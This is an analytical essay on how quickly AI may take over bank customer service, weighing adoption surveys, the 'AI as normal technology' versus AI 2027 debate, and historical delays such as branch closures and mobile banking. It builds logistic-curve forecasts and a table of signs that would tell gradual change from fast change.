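Surveys suggest that people will talk to a bank's AI long before they let an AI run their finances. EMARKETER's *Banks find AI's sweet spot* reports that fewer than one in ten customers dealing with a bank's AI ask to speak to a person. The share is highest for lost cards and fraud and lowest for cheque orders. These figures leave out anyone who hung up in annoyance before being counted.

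People are more cautious about giving AI their data. According to Professional Paraplanner's *Mills Review underlines importance of AI regulatory oversight*, 24% of British consumers who use AI in financial services have uploaded personal financial data, and 13% would let it see their finances in real time. Both shares are surely lower among all adults, since these people already use AI for money matters. An agent that moves savings around every month needs that kind of access, so distrust could hold back customers' own agents much more than the bank's AI.

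The bank's AI also only has to be better than the service customers get now. Deloitte's *AI-assisted customer service in banks* describes callers who prove their identity, explain a problem, get transferred and explain it all again, often without getting a solution. Deloitte sells advice on call centres, its forecast about branches was badly wrong, and its 2026 survey covered only 100 customers and 30 executives. But most people who have phoned a bank will recognise its description.

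Of the causes of past delays, demographics matter least for AI timelines, because bank customers can often be served by AI without changing their routines. Mobile banking required millions of people to change theirs. Schickling reports that the share of bank customers who mainly used branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, an average decline of 7.4% a year. But a customer who phones the bank doesn't have to do anything differently when an AI answers, and one who visits a branch may never learn that the clerk's answer came from a machine. Among British account holders aged 75 or over, 17% do no digital banking, but most of them can presumably still use a telephone.

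When a bank puts AI behind the phone line or the counter, its staff and managers have to change rather than its customers. They can't take decades to adapt, as customers could, though they can resist, as Commonwealth Bank's union did over the voice bot. Customers' age matters again if the new service depends on them using their own AI agents to deal with the bank.

### Can AI do its own integration?

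Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it can supply its own complementary assets. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that it can. A company adopting computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, but he thinks a sufficiently capable AI could do all that work itself. A firm could sign a contract one day, and by the next the AI could be connecting itself to the firm's systems and have a plan for training the staff.

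Oks adds that better ways of working used to arrive when old managers left or old equipment wore out, and that AI would not need to wait for either.

Banks have not yet reorganised their work around AI. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a bank where adding AI to the existing process could resolve only 20% of calls about car loan payments. To resolve the other 80%, the bank first had to change its data and the procedures that several departments shared. McKinsey adds that an AI assistant is little help to an employee who spends 70% of the day switching between ten old computer systems. McKinsey earns money from this kind of reorganisation, so it has an incentive to emphasise the need for it.

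AI could do part of this work, because joining ten systems is largely a matter of writing software. Other parts still need people:

- *Data access.* The people in charge of each system have to let the AI in, and a bank has good reasons to grant access slowly.
- *Checking.* In BCG's *How retail banks can put agentic AI to work* (2026), an agent gathers a new customer's identity checks, fraud signals and credit data into a risk summary, and the bank approves or refuses only after a person has reviewed it.
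- *Responsibility.* Someone has to answer to the regulator and the customer.

A bank can have a person review every case and still need far fewer staff. Suppose a case takes 50 minutes to prepare and 10 minutes to decide. If AI does the preparation, the bank needs only a sixth of the staff time per case.

Some obstacles would remain even if the software were perfect. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Institutions like that need many parties to agree on a change, and better software does not make them agree.

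### What each side answers the other

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, even if AI capabilities keep advancing quickly. On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change the expected pace of those effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) keeps that view but objects to treating the obstacles as a reason to stop the discussion. If clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, the next question is how to make trials faster. This matters for forecasting because a delay caused by a rule can end when the rule changes, as happened with American cheques.

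The AI Futures Project, a research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest adopters set the speed. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals.

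Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently asked different things, so this dispute is partly about what counts as use. Each side is partly right about banks. A clerk can't easily connect a private chatbot to customers' accounts, so bank staff are less able than doctors to use AI without their employer's involvement. But customers can use their own AI agents without asking the bank.

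The deeper disagreement is about AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks that within two to ten years AI will improve itself fast enough to make earlier patterns irrelevant. It argues that few of the usual obstacles apply inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own products, and that a superintelligent system could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI's design does not remove these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

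Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this. They report rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, but when they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The two camps have similar expectations for the next few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could do virtually everything that top human workers do. They also agreed that AI this capable would not behave like a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Neither camp would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

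One of their shared expectations already looks too cautious. They did not expect AI to be making independent scientific discoveries in early 2029, but it was solving open problems in mathematics by late 2026. As with the panels that forecast test scores, even people who expected fast progress underestimated it.

Forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly have also moved their dates later. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to the lead author's median estimate when they began writing. By November 2025, three of the writers had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such a system, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario that April.

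Oks expects the gap between what AI can do and its economic effects to close faster than earlier gaps did, because AI can think and act for itself. He also expects few job losses until firms reorganise around AI, so he in effect expects one camp to be right at first and the other later. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, uses past delays to lengthen his forecast even though he expects superintelligence. He defines the gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of office and professional jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. His ten-year estimate starts from the roughly twenty years that personal computers took, which he shortens because AI has so far spread faster. He attributes nearly all the chance of a longer delay to regulation.

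### Half of bank contacts by 2030

Suppose someone forecasts at the end of 2026 that AI will handle half of bank customers' contacts from start to finish by the end of 2030. A *contact* is any call, chat or message that a customer starts. "From start to finish" means that no staff take part and the customer does not have to come back about the same problem.

Nobody publishes a count of such contacts, so the starting share is a guess. 10% of all contacts, the level Gartner forecast for call centres in 2026, seems reasonable. EMARKETER reports that banks' AI systems "contain" between 41% and 94% of contacts, depending on the task, but those figures cover only contacts that reach the AI, and a contained contact is one that never reached a person, whether or not the problem was solved. McKinsey warns that a bot can contain 90% of disputes while customers ring back three days later. If a third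 of those customers ring back, the bot has settled only 60% of disputes.

On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 50% in four years requires a growth rate k of ln(9)/4, or about 0.55 per year. The share of American households that bank mainly by phone rose from 5.5% to 48.3% in ten years, a k of about 0.28. The forecast therefore requires AI to spread about twice as fast as mobile banking did. At mobile banking's rate, AI's share of contacts would reach half around the end of 2034, or the end of 2031 if the true starting share is 20%.

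Other methods use past delays to lengthen a new four-year forecast. One adds the number of years by which an old forecast was late. Another lengthens the new forecast in proportion, so if an old prediction took three times as long as expected to come true, four years become twelve.

| Past forecast | Years expected | Years taken | New date if the delay is added | New date if the period is stretched |
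|---|---|---|---|---|
| American branches halve (1995) | 10 | over 31 so far | after 2051 | after 2039 |
| Businesses use less paper (1975) | 5 | 26 | 2051 | 2047 |
| British branches halve (1995) | 10 | about 23 | 2043 | 2036 |
| British cash falls to 16% of payments (2018) | 9 | 3 | 2024 | 2028 |

Adding the past delay to an AI forecast gives a four-year forecast as many extra years as a ten-year one, and for cash it produces a date that has already passed. Stretching the forecast in proportion makes more sense, but the resulting dates still range from 2028 to the late 2040s. Each date rests on a single case, so the choice of case matters far more than the arithmetic.

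American branches are probably the worst guide. Banks kept them because they brought in deposits, but a call about a missing card brings in nothing, so banks have less reason to keep staff answering such calls. Paper is also a poor guide, because replacing it required office workers to change how they read and wrote. British branches are a closer comparison, because banks there were cutting costs with few legal limits. Cash is similar in one respect. Contactless cards reached people who already carried cards, and AI can reach customers through a telephone number they already use. Mobile banking's pace gives a date between the British ones, so the mid-2030s looks like a better central estimate than 2030, with a wide margin on both sides. The EU's right to a human hardly affects the date, because most contacts concern accounts that customers already have.

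The forecast could also come true without any job losses. Suppose a bank gets 100 contacts an hour, of which staff handle 90 and AI handles 10. If customers' own agents then send 80 more routine questions an hour and the bank's AI answers them all, AI handles 90 of 180 contacts, or half, while staff still handle 90. Similarly, the number of tellers held steady when Americans took up cash machines.

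### Why a late change can be a fast one

Branches, paper and cash all stayed in wide use for years and then declined quickly. One reason is that a customer can stop using the old service only when every part of the new one works. A customer service contact might have ten steps, such as confirming the caller's identity, finding the right payment and reversing a fee. If AI gets each step right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 11% of contacts (0.8 to the power of ten). At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. An improvement from 80% to 95% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the number of completed contacts by more than five.

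Fixed costs have the same effect. A call centre needs supervisors, software and a building however few calls it takes, so the cost per call rises as calls decline, much as the cost per cash payment did for Swedish shops. Closing the centre then makes more financial sense each year.

A bank that waits until 2035 to adopt AI will install the AI available then. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will go from doing most office jobs to outperforming top human experts in most fields within four years, well before the ten years he allows for diffusion are up. If he is right, the last firms to adopt AI will replace staff with far more capable systems than the first firms did.

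A later start therefore does not make the transition gentler. If employers stop hiring, a workforce shrinks by about 2.5% a year through retirement alone. At that rate, starting now, it would halve by about 2054 without layoffs. If nothing happened for ten years and the workforce then shrank by 10% a year, roughly the recent pace of British branch closures, it would halve by about 2043, and most of those jobs would go through layoffs or resignations. Young people would also have spent those ten years training for the work.

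The lack of widespread job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI is weak evidence for Schickling's claim that people's fears are overblown, because a slow change and a delayed one look almost the same in employment figures for the first few years.

### Signs of which pattern AI is following

Useful signs are those that would differ between the two patterns before many jobs have gone.

| Sign | If change stays gradual | If fast change is near |
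|---|---|---|
| Contacts that AI settles, not counting those where the customer returns | up a few points a year, as banks rework one process at a time | doubling within a year or two at many banks |
| Connecting AI to a bank's old systems | takes years and many consultants | AI does most of it in weeks |
| General-purpose personal assistants | need watching on ordinary errands | work straight away for most people |
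| Losses caused by an agent's mistake | banks and AI companies dispute each case | a law or industry rule says who pays |
| New banks with few staff | attract second accounts | become people's main bank |
| AI research by agents | expert reviewers mostly reject it | expert reviewers routinely accept it |
| Call-centre employment | falls no faster than people leave | falls faster, even outside a recession |

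According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents from OpenAI and Meta could settle whether such an assistant exists, but only if there are figures on how often they complete an errand unaided. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly as models improve, so there should be a published record of those results.

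The most important sign to watch is AI doing most of the work of integrating itself into businesses, because that would separate it from every earlier case. Banks had to wait for others to supply what was missing. If a bank like the one McKinsey describes went from using AI on 20% of its car loan calls to 60% in a few months, with AI doing most of the reorganising, the dates in the table of past forecasts would be far too late.
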